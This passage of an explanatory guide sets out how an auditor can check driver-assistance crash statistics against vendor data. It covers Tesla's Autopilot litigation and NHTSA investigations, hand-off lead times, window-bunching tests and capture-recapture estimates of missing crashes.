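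That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui describe what followed in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because this could start a software update and destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

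The plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire snapshot and made their own video from it. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and later a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that other log data, which Tesla had produced late, would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away at that speed.

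They accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot, trying to delete it, and discouraging the police investigator from requesting it. They also said Tesla had falsely told the court that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash. Tesla admitted it had held the snapshot from the beginning. It called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence, and said it had no reason to try the consultant's "unconventional and untested" recovery methods.

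In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She found the company negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analyzing the snapshot, but refused to punish it by deciding the case in their favor. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on the company's central database, though this testimony does not establish a motive.

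At trial, Tesla argued that the recovered video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including about $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Fortune (2025), it argued that the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had "led the jury astray". In its motion, Tesla (2025) also pointed out that the court had found the link between the company's handling of data after the crash and the plaintiffs' injuries too weak to support punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief in July supporting Tesla's position,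 lists the appeal as pending.

For an auditor, the data dispute matters more than the verdict. A vendor that says it has no record may simply have failed to find it, so the auditor should ask how it searched. Recovering the data from the car may not work next time. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### A model information request

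Auditors can start with the request NHTSA sent Tesla in August 2022 while investigating Autopilot. For each crash on an attached list, NHTSA (2022) asked how long the system had been in use and in which mode, which warnings the driver received, and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. It also asked for the software version and the timing of automatic braking and of the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs. Other questions covered total and assisted mileage and the method behind Tesla's published safety report. Tesla had to give the source of the information in each answer and the date it last gathered that information.

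The letter has gaps for an audit of hand-offs. It mostly asks for values that Tesla would extract from its logs, rather than the logs themselves. It also has no separate question about when the last period of assisted driving ended or what ended it. A request that fills these gaps could read as follows:

1. **Crashes covered.** List every crash in which the system was engaged, or the driver tried to engage it, at any time from 30 seconds before first contact until the crash ended.
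2. **Raw time series.** For each crash, provide all stored signals from 60 seconds before first contact until the vehicle stopped, at the original sampling rate. Include speed, acceleration, steering, pedal positions, detected objects and the system's commands.
3. **Changes of engagement state.** Give the time of every activation, rejected activation, override, partial cancellation and disengagement, with separate entries for steering and speed control. Include the cause code for each change and a key to the codes.
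4. **Warnings.** Give the type, start and end of every warning, and any evidence that the driver responded.
5. **Versions.** Identify the software, firmware and hardware in the vehicle at the time, and any later change to the meaning of a signal or code.
6. **Clocks.** State which clock stamped each record, its known error, and the event treated as the moment of impact.
7. **Video.** Provide the original exterior and interior footage, with the time of each frame.
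8. **Data loss.** Mark all gaps, failed uploads, dropped messages and overwritten periods. Do not replace missing values with zero.
9. **Retention and searches.** List every known copy, including those in the vehicle, and when each was or will be deleted. Suspend deletion. If a record cannot be found, state which systems and identifiers were searched and provide the upload logs.
10. **Hashes.** Provide a hash of each original file, the date of the calculation and the method used.
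11. **Format.** Supply the data in a searchable, documented format, along with any software needed to read it.

The 60 seconds in the second item is a judgment call. It covers the Standing General Order's window and leaves another half-minute to see how the situation developed. If the vendor stores less than 60 seconds, it should say so under data loss.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, a new calculation will give a different code. The hash cannot reveal changes made before it was first calculated, so the auditor should obtain hashes early and, where possible, compare the vendor's files with a copy from the car. Nobody should power on the car's computers until a specialist has made that copy.

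NHTSA can back its requests with civil penalties, which in 2022 reached $24,423 per violation per day. A private auditor has no such power and needs a contract with the vendor, a court order or the consent of the cars' owners. An insurer or fleet buyer can write the request into the purchase contract before any crash, and a hospital buying diagnostic software can do the same for the software's logged predictions.

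## Comparing hand-off times with crash times

Once an auditor has the crash records, the central test, which has five steps, is to compare the time control passed to the driver with the time of impact. The test requires records of every crash in the period, including those attributed to manual driving, because the vendor counts a crash as manual if the hand-off came before its attribution window.

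### Step 1: Compute the lead times

For each crash, the auditor subtracts the time of the last hand-off from the time of the first impact. Crashes in which the system was still active at impact form one separate group, and crashes after at least 30 seconds of manual driving form another.

The auditor needs two lead times for a system that switches off in stages. If automatic steering stops six seconds before impact and cruise control stays on, the driver steers for those six seconds but never regains control of the speed. The auditor should run the later steps once with each lead time, since the choice can move the crash into or out of a window.

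The auditor should also work from raw status changes. When Wang and Zhou compiled their hand-off data, they ignored gaps in engagement shorter than a second and required the system to stay on, and then off, for a minimum time. This filtering removes brief status changes from records of ordinary driving, but in a crash record it could erase a real abort half a second before impact.

The auditor should record separate timestamps for the driver's first action and the disengagement. They are usually less than a tenth of a second apart, so the difference matters mainly for crashes near the edge of a time window. If clock differences leave a range, such as 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, the auditor should use both ends of the range in the remaining steps.

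### Step 2: Classify what ended control

| What ended control | What the records usually contain | What can mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System abort | A fault code or limit code, with no driver input just before it | A driver who cancels with a button or stalk leaves no pedal or steering trace either |
| Deliberate override | Firm braking, steering or acceleration before the status changes | The driver may have been escaping a mistake by the system |
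| Accidental disengagement by the driver's input | Pressure on the wheel, after which automatic steering stops and the driver does not correct the car's path | The log may use the same code as for a deliberate override |
| Emergency braking | Automatic braking that starts before the status changes, with no pressure on the pedal | A log with only "brakes on" suggests that the driver braked |
| Power loss at impact | Signals that stop at or after first contact | A missing final message can look like a disengagement |

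Crashes in which the system lost power at impact belong with those in which it was active, because a power loss is not a hand-off. Crashes involving emergency braking are less clear, because another function of the car has taken over the brakes and the driver may have done nothing. The auditor should report these emergency-braking crashes separately.

Pedal and steering data do not always show what caused a hand-off. Of the 308 hand-offs in the main analysis by Wang and Zhou, 209 began with the brake, 18 with steering and 15 with the accelerator. In the other 66, about a fifth, the driver had used neither the pedals nor the wheel in the two seconds before the hand-off. The system may have disengaged on its own in those cases, or the driver may have pressed a button. An auditor needs the vendor's cause codes to tell which.

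Sensors that detect hands on the wheel do not settle the question either. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation had detailed logs for 43 crashes, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. Those drivers may have been touching the wheel without steering.

Two people should classify each crash independently, without knowing its lead time, so that the lead time doesn't influence how they classify borderline crashes. Some disagreement is normal. When members of Wang and Zhou's team relabeled 325 clips by type of maneuver without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time. Classifying crashes by cause takes at least as much judgment.

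### Step 3: Plot the lead times and recompute the rate

The auditor then plots the lead times as a histogram and recalculates the assisted crash rate for every window from 0 to 30 seconds. Suppose a fleet had 200 crashes and drove 100 million miles with the system on. The system was active at impact in 40 crashes, and the driver had been in control for at least 30 seconds in 63. The other 97 crashes happened less than 30 seconds after a hand-off.

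| Lead time | Crashes | Shortest window that includes them all | Assisted crashes under that window | Crashes per million assisted miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active at impact | 40 | 0 s | 40 | 0.40 |
| up to 1 s | 30 | 1 s | 70 | 0.70 |
| 1 to 4 s | 29 | 4 s | 99 | 0.99 |
| 4 to 5 s | 4 | 5 s | 103 | 1.03 |
| 5 to 6 s | 16 | 6 s | 119 | 1.19 |
| 6 to 10 s | 10 | 10 s | 129 | 1.29 |
| 10 to 30 s | 8 | 30 s | 137 | 1.37 |

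A vendor that counted only crashes with the system active at impact would report 0.40 crashes per million miles, less than a third of the rate under a 30-second window. A five-second window would give three-quarters of the 30-second rate. The choice of window matters most here when the window is short, because extending it from zero to one second adds 30 crashes, while extending it from 10 to 30 seconds adds only eight.

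The auditor should repeat the calculation for each cause of hand-off. If system aborts precede most of the crashes in the first second after hand-off, an active-at-impact rule mainly hides crashes in which the system disengaged on its own. If deliberate overrides precede most of them, the rule mainly hides crashes in which the driver saw the danger and acted too late.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by NHTSA staff, covers ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the system was engaged at some point in the last 30 seconds before impact. In 2021, a safety driver had intentionally disengaged the system before impact in 28% of the 65 crashes involving light vehicles. In another 11%, a safety driver was present and the system was not engaged at impact. A rule that counts only crashes in which the system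 was active at impact would therefore have excluded about 25 of the 65. In the first half of 2025, the same rule would have excluded only about 4% of 434 crashes.

That decline came from the growth of driverless fleets. By 2025, 89% of the crashes involved cars with no safety driver. Among crashes with a safety driver, the system was off at impact in about four out of ten, roughly the same share as in 2021.

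The crashes that an active-at-impact rule would drop also differ from the rest. Espeland counts 303 sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction. The automated vehicle struck the other one in 18 of them, and the system was off at impact in 9 of those (50%). In the 285 where the other vehicle did the striking, the system was off in 22 (8%). Eighteen is a small number, and some safety drivers may have caused the contact by swerving. The presentation does not give lead times, so it can't be used to work out how many of these crashes a five-second window would restore.

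### Step 4: Compare with chance

Some hand-offs would fall shortly before a crash even if the two were unrelated. If hand-offs occur once per 600 seconds of driving on average, about 5% of random 30-second windows contain one (30 divided by 600). About 10 of the 200 crashes should therefore have a hand-off in the last 30 seconds by coincidence, but 97 of the fleet's crashes did. If hand-offs occur at random times, a count of 17 or more would come up only about 2% of the time.

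Coincidental hand-offs should also be spread evenly, at about one for every three seconds of lead time. At that rate, we would expect 6.7 between 10 and 30 seconds before impact. The fleet had eight, so there is little sign of a connection that early. We would expect 8.3 between five and 30 seconds, but the fleet had 34. About 26 of the crashes that a five-second rule excludes therefore need another explanation.

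A hand-off can be connected with a crash even if the system did not fail. A driver may take over because another car has run a red light, and the crash may happen anyway. A driver may also take over in good time and then make a mistake. The comparison with chance only estimates how many hand-offs were connected with a crash, so the auditor has to read the individual records to learn what each connection was.

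The result depends heavily on the 600-second figure, which has to come from driving similar to the driving before the crashes. In about 60% of the clips Wang and Zhou collected, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or sign. Many crashes happen in the same places. If hand-offs near intersections occur once per 200 seconds, about 14% of 30-second windows there contain one, so about 28 of 200 intersection crashes should have a hand-off in their window by coincidence.

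The auditor should therefore draw the comparison windows from the same drivers, types of road and speeds. Wang and Zhou chose comparison episodes from the same drives and aimed for similar speeds, but they accepted only episodes with no disengagement within 60 seconds. That condition suited their purpose, but an auditor who copied it would find no coincidences.

The 5% applies to all crashes, whether the system was on or off. If the auditor looks only at crashes under manual control, the calculation has to use manual driving time. In a fleet that drives half the time with the system on, one hand-off per 600 seconds of driving means one per 300 seconds of manual driving, so the expected share rises to about 10%.

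Research on driver takeovers gives some idea of how long after a hand-off a crash should still be linked to it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review covers conditionally automated driving, in which the driver is allowed to stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly should be faster, but one who has stopped paying attention may not be.

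Danger can also continue after the driver has responded. Wang and Zhou followed cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the hand-off. They considered a conflict resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing or time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level. The median time to resolution was 2.1 seconds, but they estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. The estimate assumes that conflicts whose records ended early, for example because the sensors lost the vehicle ahead, would have ended like the others.

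Five seconds is therefore long enough for a typical takeover but too short for many slower ones. These studies do not show that 30 seconds is the right length either. NHTSA has asked for more data and research on its window, and Senator Markey's office has asked the agency whether it has evaluated Tesla's shorter one. A histogram of lead times from a real fleet, with coincidences subtracted, would help evaluate both windows.

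### Step 5: Test for bunching outside the window

If a vendor uses a five-second window, an auditor should check whether suspiciously many crashes fall just outside it. In the invented fleet, four hand-offs came between four and five seconds before impact and 16 came between five and six.

Social scientists face a similar problem when they use regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, such as elections that a party narrowly won or lost. The comparison fails if someone could push cases across the cutoff, so researchers count how many lie close to it on each side. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) gives an example from US Senate elections, with 16 cases just below the cutoff and 25 just above. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 21.1% of the time, so the count is no evidence of manipulation.

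The auditor can use the same calculation, a binomial test, on the 20 hand-offs between four and six seconds. If each was equally likely to fall on either side of the five-second line, the probability of 16 or more falling outside the window is 0.6%. That figure is valid only if the auditor decided to test for an excess outside the window before looking at the data. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of 16 inside, the the figure has to be doubled to 1.2%.

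The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **An even split is the right expectation.** Lead times usually become rarer further from the impact, so slightly more hand-offs should fall inside the line than outside. If the expected split were 60 to 40 in favor of the inside, the probability of 16 or more outside would drop to about 0.03%. Assuming an even split is therefore cautious in this case. It would be misleading if the system were designed to return control about five and a half seconds before a predicted collision.
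- **The crashes are independent.** If one software fault caused eight of the 16, they should not count as eight separate pieces of evidence.
- **The cutoff came from the vendor's published rule.** An auditor who tries every possible cutoff from one to 29 seconds will probably find an uneven split somewhere.
- **The lead times are accurate enough.** A clock error of half a second could move many hand-offs across the line.

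The auditor also chooses how wide a range to compare on each side of the cutoff. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), an earlier volume under the same title, advises repeating the test with narrower and wider ranges. An auditor could use half a second, one second and two seconds. The narrowest range contains few crashes, while the normal decline in lead times affects the result more in the widest.

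With hundreds of hand-offs, an auditor can use a density test. It estimates how common each lead time is on each side of the cutoff, then checks whether the two estimates meet there. The test flags a jump at five seconds but not a steady decline. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) traces this approach to a 2008 test by McCrary and describes a newer version by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma that is more reliable close to the cutoff. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) offers another test for a jump that works much like a binomial test but does not assume that cases near the cutoff fall on either side at random.

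Rounded times cause problems for density tests, which assume a score that can take any value. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) warns that this assumption is often hard to justify. If a vendor rounds lead times down to whole seconds, a hand-off 5.9 seconds before impact is recorded as 5 and falls on the edge of the window. If the vendor rounds to the nearest second, a hand-off at 4.6 seconds is also recorded as 5. People who estimate times also favor round numbers such as five. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* notes that the binomial test works with rounded scores and describes a test by Frandsen designed for them. Neither test can determine which side of the cutoff a rounded hand-off was on, so the auditor should ask for the original times.

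The test's main weakness is small samples. With four hand-offs near the line, even a split of four to none has a 6% probability of occurring by chance, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Even with 20 hand-offs, if a vendor's practices pushed 70% of them outside the window, the test would miss the problem about 58% of the time, because at least 15 would have to fall outside to pass the threshold. Finding no bunching therefore does not rule out this problem for a vendor with few crashes.

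When the test does find bunching, it is more likely to come from how the vendor counted crashes than from the car's software. To hand off just over five seconds before an impact, the software would have to predict the collision while the car was still 440 feet away at 60 mph. The vendor may instead have picked the window after seeing where the lead times fell, or used a late definition of "impact", which makes every lead time longer. The neighboring seconds can help to separate these explanations from missing crashes. If the vendor had only deleted crashes with lead times of four to five seconds, there would be a dip just inside the five-second line but no surplus just outside it. The invented fleet has both. Showing that anyone meant to mislead would take other evidence.

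Outsiders can't easily apply these steps to Tesla's crash reports. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes under the Standing General Order as confidential business information.

### The Autopilot investigation

The best-known finding on lead times comes from NHTSA's investigation EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024. The average lead time was less than one second in 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes.

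Tesla's window and NHTSA's both include a hand-off that late, so Tesla's safety figures should include these crashes. Only a rule that requires the system to be active at impact would exclude them. Tesla described its five-second rule in its 2020 impact report, but an auditor still has to check that the company applied it.

The average also limits how many of the 16 crashes a five-second rule could have missed. The 16 lead times average less than one second, so they total less than 16 seconds, and no more than three of them can have been five seconds or longer. To find crashes that Tesla's rule omits and NHTSA's includes, an auditor has to look at lead times between five and 30 seconds.

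The finding still shows how little the hand-off helped. In nine of the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had additional data, the car gave no visual or audible alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the collision, and in four of those nine it gave none at any point during that period of Autopilot use. A driver who looked up only when Autopilot quit would have had less than a second to respond, whereas in the crashes with video, a driver who had been watching the road would have had about eight seconds.

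The investigation later grew to 956 crashes. NHTSA analyzed 446 of them in detail, with video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions, along with video and logs for some of them. It set aside 489, and the first three rows below make up the 377 mentioned earlier:

| Reason for setting the crash aside | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
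| The evidence was indeterminate | 131 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, divides the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged the automatic steering.

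The 81 crashes in the third row of the table are worth re-examining in an audit of hand-offs, because "not fully engaged" can describe either a car that Autopilot had never controlled on that trip or one in which automatic steering had stopped ten seconds before the crash. Seven of these crashes were fatal, and the published analysis does not give the time between hand-off and crash.

The 211 frontal crashes show why an active-at-impact rule is misleading. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where NHTSA could measure this. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the agency examined drivers' actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. Braking normally disengages Autopilot, so many drivers who did brake would have switched it off in the final second. An active-at-impact rule would exclude those crashes even though Autopilot had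 driven almost the entire approach.

The 111 accidental disengagements differ because some have longer lead times. A five-second rule that treated the steering override as the hand-off could have missed up to 12 of the 55 that NHTSA analyzed in detail. At that rate, it would miss about 24 of the 111. It would miss fewer if the vendor treated the system as active until cruise control also stopped.

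These crashes also show why "the driver disengaged it" is an incomplete explanation. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to steer, and its automatic steering then switched off. The competing systems NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. The same pressure on the wheel would have caused a lasting hand-off in a Tesla but only a brief one in those cars. NHTSA attributed the crashes to the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design.

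### The crash in Katy, Texas

Conversely, including the fatal June 2026 crash in Katy in the assisted count could make Full Self-Driving (Supervised) look worse than it was. The driver overrode the system with the accelerator, and *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that the NTSB's preliminary data suggested the software was not to blame.

Under an active-at-impact rule, a vendor could log the same crash as "engaged" or "not engaged" from the same data, depending on how it defines "active". The NTSB writes both that the driver had Full Self-Driving engaged at the time of the crash and that he had manually overridden it. Pressing the accelerator can switch off some driver-assistance systems, while others stay engaged and resume control when the driver lifts their foot. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of their timing measure because of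 such differences.

Under a five-second window, the crash would count if the override began less than five seconds before impact, or if the vendor considered the system active throughout. The NTSB has not published how long before impact the override began. If the car was traveling at the 30 mph speed limit when the driver floored the accelerator, it would have needed about 3.6 seconds to reach 70 mph at half the acceleration of gravity, or about 6.1 seconds at three-tenths. By this rough estimate, the crash could fall on either side of Tesla's five-second cutoff.

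A 30-second window would almost certainly include the crash, and NHTSA's order would require a report because someone died. The agency has opened a special investigation of the crash. A published crash rate that used the same rule would count the crash against Full Self-Driving even if the driver alone caused it.

Classifying the cause helps, but the preliminary data are not enough to do that because they show that the driver pressed the accelerator but not why. A deliberate override by a driver who wanted to speed would leave a similar record to an accidental override by a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

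An auditor should report the assisted crash rate with and without this crash, and explain the difference. If the final investigation finds that the system played no part, the crash belongs in the manual count, because the human comparison figures also include drivers who speed or press the wrong pedal. A rule that excluded every crash after a driver's override would go too far, because it would also remove crashes in which the system failed to brake for a stopped truck and the driver braked one second too late.

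## Finding crashes and miles missing from the vendor's data

Comparing hand-off times with crash times works only for crashes that are in the vendor's file. If a crash destroyed the car's antenna and nobody told the vendor, there is no lead time to calculate. Missing miles make the crash rate too high for whichever kind of driving they belong to. If they are missing from the comparison group, the vendor's system looks safer than it is.

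### How crashes go missing

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that a broken antenna or a missing cellular connection can keep Tesla from learning of even a severe crash. Tesla also received data mostly on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device (an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a hood that lifts to protect pedestrians), but a crash can injure someone without setting off any of these.

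Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Comparing companies by their number of reports would therefore penalize those with better telemetry. When NHTSA released the first data under its Standing General Order in 2022, telemetry was the most common source of crash reports, followed by consumer complaints for Level 2 systems and field reports for automated driving systems.

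A gap in telemetry distorts a crash rate less if the miles go missing along with the crashes. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 100 million miles. If faulty communication units stop a tenth of the cars from reporting all year, the vendor's data will be missing about 10 crashes and 10 million miles, and the rate will stay at one crash per million miles. If instead 10 of the crashes destroy the car's antenna, the data will be missing those 10 crashes but hardly any miles, and the rate will fall to 0.9.

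A comparison of assisted and manual driving in the same fleet can still be valid if the same share of crashes is missing from each. But a larger share may be missing from assisted driving, because it happens more on highways, where crashes at high speed are more likely to wreck the antenna.

Some crashes never trigger a sensor. Under the Standing General Order, a car counts as involved in a crash if it contributes to another vehicle's impact, for example by braking suddenly, even if nothing touches it. The vendor would usually have to hear about such a crash from a person.

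Data on a crash can also reach the vendor's servers without the crash being counted. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) into crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving met glare, airborne dust or other conditions that reduced visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it was investigating. It did not estimate how many crashes were missing, but it had identified only nine, one of them fatal, so even a few more would matter.

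NHTSA (2026) planned to analyze six more incidents after the upgrade. In July it sent Tesla new questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It then gave the company until September 23 to complete eight of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, AQ25002, into crash reports Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 such reports. Most involved crashes that Tesla had to report within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

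The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has notice of a crash, so the time between the crash and its report does not show how late the company was. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include a press article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts, so a company cannot wait for its telemetry before reporting.

An auditor therefore needs the dates of the crash, the first notice and the report. A long delay before the notice suggests the vendor is bad at detecting crashes, while a long delay after it suggests the vendor is slow to file. In the visibility investigation, Tesla reported a fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened on November 28, 2023. NHTSA's summary does not give the date Tesla learned of the crash. Many of the 123 report numbers are also consecutive, as an auditor would expect if the company were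 clearing a backlog.

NHTSA's questions indicate what it thought might have gone wrong. In an October 2025 letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA asked about outages in Tesla's databases and telemetry, and about communication modules that had failed without any crash damage. It also understood that Tesla had found some datasets that were not feeding into its reports and had started working through the backlog. For some of the late reports, Tesla listed the source of its notice as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked when the first employee learned of each of those crashes, since a company can hold crash data for months before anyone looks at it.

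The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed the crash on a drunk driver, according to a news article cited in the letter. The company may have had a valid reason for not reporting it, for example if the system had been off for more than 30 seconds before the crash.

In a September version of the letter, NHTSA mentioned allegations that Tesla was not reporting some crashes it knew about from customers' claims, and asked for a list of them. In the October version, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its other data do not support.

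Tesla responded in November 2025 and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, because they describe how the company finds and investigates incidents and could help competitors. An outside auditor would need much of that information to judge whether Tesla has fixed the problem. The inquiry was still open in the fall of 2026, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

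Late reports make the most recent months look safest. *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (Anderson, 2026), citing an analysis by Electrek, reports that Tesla's count for May 2026 grew by 139 crashes between two releases of the federal data. The revised count was apparently 207, so the earlier release included only about a third of those crashes. Dividing the earlier count by the full mileage for May would have given a crash rate about a third as high as the revised one. An auditor should save every monthly release, measure how long the counts keep growing, and leave out months too recent for their counts to have settled.

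Companies once had to file a report each month even if they had no crashes, but NHTSA dropped that requirement in 2025. A month without reports can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it didn't report them.

### Matching against outside records

An auditor can look for crashes that the vendor missed by checking the vendor's records for each crash on a list that someone else compiled. NHTSA does some of this with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints. In 2026, it declined to require independent verification of companies' reports, arguing that this would add to the burden and delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh.

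Every outside list has gaps. Police reports usually identify the car, the place and the time, but many minor crashes never reach the police. Insurers hear about more of the minor crashes, but not those where drivers pay for the repairs themselves. Hospitals treat injured people whether or not the police came, but they rarely record which car a patient was in, so the auditor has to match on date, place and age. Complaints are the least complete source, though drivers often mention in them whether they were using the system.

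The vehicle identification number is the best way to match two records. A regulator can usually get it, but NHTSA treats it as personal information and withholds it from the public. Outsiders have to match records by place, time and model, and risk confusing two similar crashes.

Police and insurance records often do not show whether driver assistance was on. The auditor should therefore start with all crashes of the vendor's cars, assisted or manual, and check which ones the vendor's telemetry detected. For the crashes it missed, data stored in the car may show whether driver assistance was on.

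### Estimating the crashes on neither list

Auditors can also use two lists to estimate how many crashes are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the vendor's list has 120 crashes, the police list has 90, and 60 are on both. The vendor found 60 of the 90 crashes known to the police, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all crashes, its 120 are two-thirds of 180. The general formula is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the overlap:

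120 × 90 / 60 = 180

Together, the lists contain 150 different crashes (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A version of the formula for small samples gives a 95% range of about 161 to 198 total crashes, which would leave 11 to 48 on neither list.

The estimate also assumes that the vendor is as likely to detect a crash known to the police as any other crash, which can cause a larger error. A severe crash is more likely to be reported to the police but also more likely to destroy the telemetry. The police list then contains many crashes that the vendor tends to miss, so the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

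Severity can also have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Severe crashes set off airbags, which makes Tesla more likely to receive data, and they also bring the police, so both lists miss the same minor crashes. The table shows one invented example of each case, both with the same totals of 120, 90 and 60.

| Case | Crashes | Vendor's list | Police list | Both lists | Estimated total | On neither list |
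|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes destroy telemetry | Severe | 40 | 63 | 36 | 70 | 3 |
| | Minor | 80 | 27 | 24 | 90 | 7 |
| | **Sum** | 120 | 90 | 60 | **160** | **10** |
| Severe crashes trigger telemetry | Severe | 72 | 60 | 54 | 80 | 2 |
| | Minor | 48 | 30 | 6 | 240 | 168 |
| | **Sum** | 120 | 90 | 60 | **320** | **170** |

An auditor who ignored severity would estimate 30 unlisted crashes in both cases, while separate estimates give 10 in one and 170 in the other. The auditor should therefore estimate each severity level separately. Even then, the figure of 240 minor crashes is uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only six. If the vendor's claim covers only crashes with an airbag deployment, the auditor can leave out the minor crashes and avoid most of this problem. Damaged antennas would still cause an error, because some airbag crashes are much more violent than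 others.

Missed matches also raise the estimate. If wrong dates or misspelled streets cause six of the 60 matches to be missed, the overlap falls to 54 and the estimate rises from 180 to 200.

The estimate will be too low if the vendor learned of some crashes from the police. Suppose this happened with 15 of the 60 crashes on both lists. Those 15 aren't evidence of how well the telemetry detects crashes, so the auditor should remove them from the vendor's list. That leaves 105 crashes on the list and an overlap of 45, and the estimate rises to 210. Reports under the Standing General Order state how the company learned of each crash, which helps an auditor find these cases.

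A third list, such as one from insurers, helps test whether the first two are independent. Among crashes known to the insurers, the auditor can check whether the vendor detected those on the police list more often than the rest. If it did, the two lists probably tend to include the same crashes, and the estimate based on them is too low.

### Redacted reports

Companies that report under the Standing General Order can claim three fields as confidential business information: the crash narrative, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. NHTSA told them in advance that it would not keep the other crash information confidential, because most of it is available from the police and from public databases.

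Tesla redacts all three fields in virtually all its reports on driver assistance, according to Electrek. Anderson says Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of 3,763 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Redacting the narrative makes it harder to match a report to a known crash or to learn what happened. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can reliably separate Autopilot crashes from Full Self-Driving crashes, so outsiders can't use the public data to check a crash rate for either.

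The public can still see the city, month, time, vehicle, road type and speed before the crash. Electrek uses these to match reports to fatal crashes covered in the local news. It converts the time from UTC to local time, compares it with the police's time, and checks that no other crash that month fits. For a motorcyclist's death in Moraine, Ohio, Tesla logged 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. local time. The police put the crash at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month.

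By October 15, 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to public accounts, none of which mentioned driver assistance. The accounts of the Moraine crash also did not identify the car as a Tesla. In Clute, Texas, police suspected a medical episode after a Model 3 left the road in a crash that killed its driver. Tesla's report put the car's speed at 104 mph, a figure Electrek found nowhere else in the public record. In two other cases, in Florida and Arizona, another vehicle rear-ended a Tesla stopped on a highway. Florida troopers could not explain why the car had stopped, but the redacted narrative might contain the reason.

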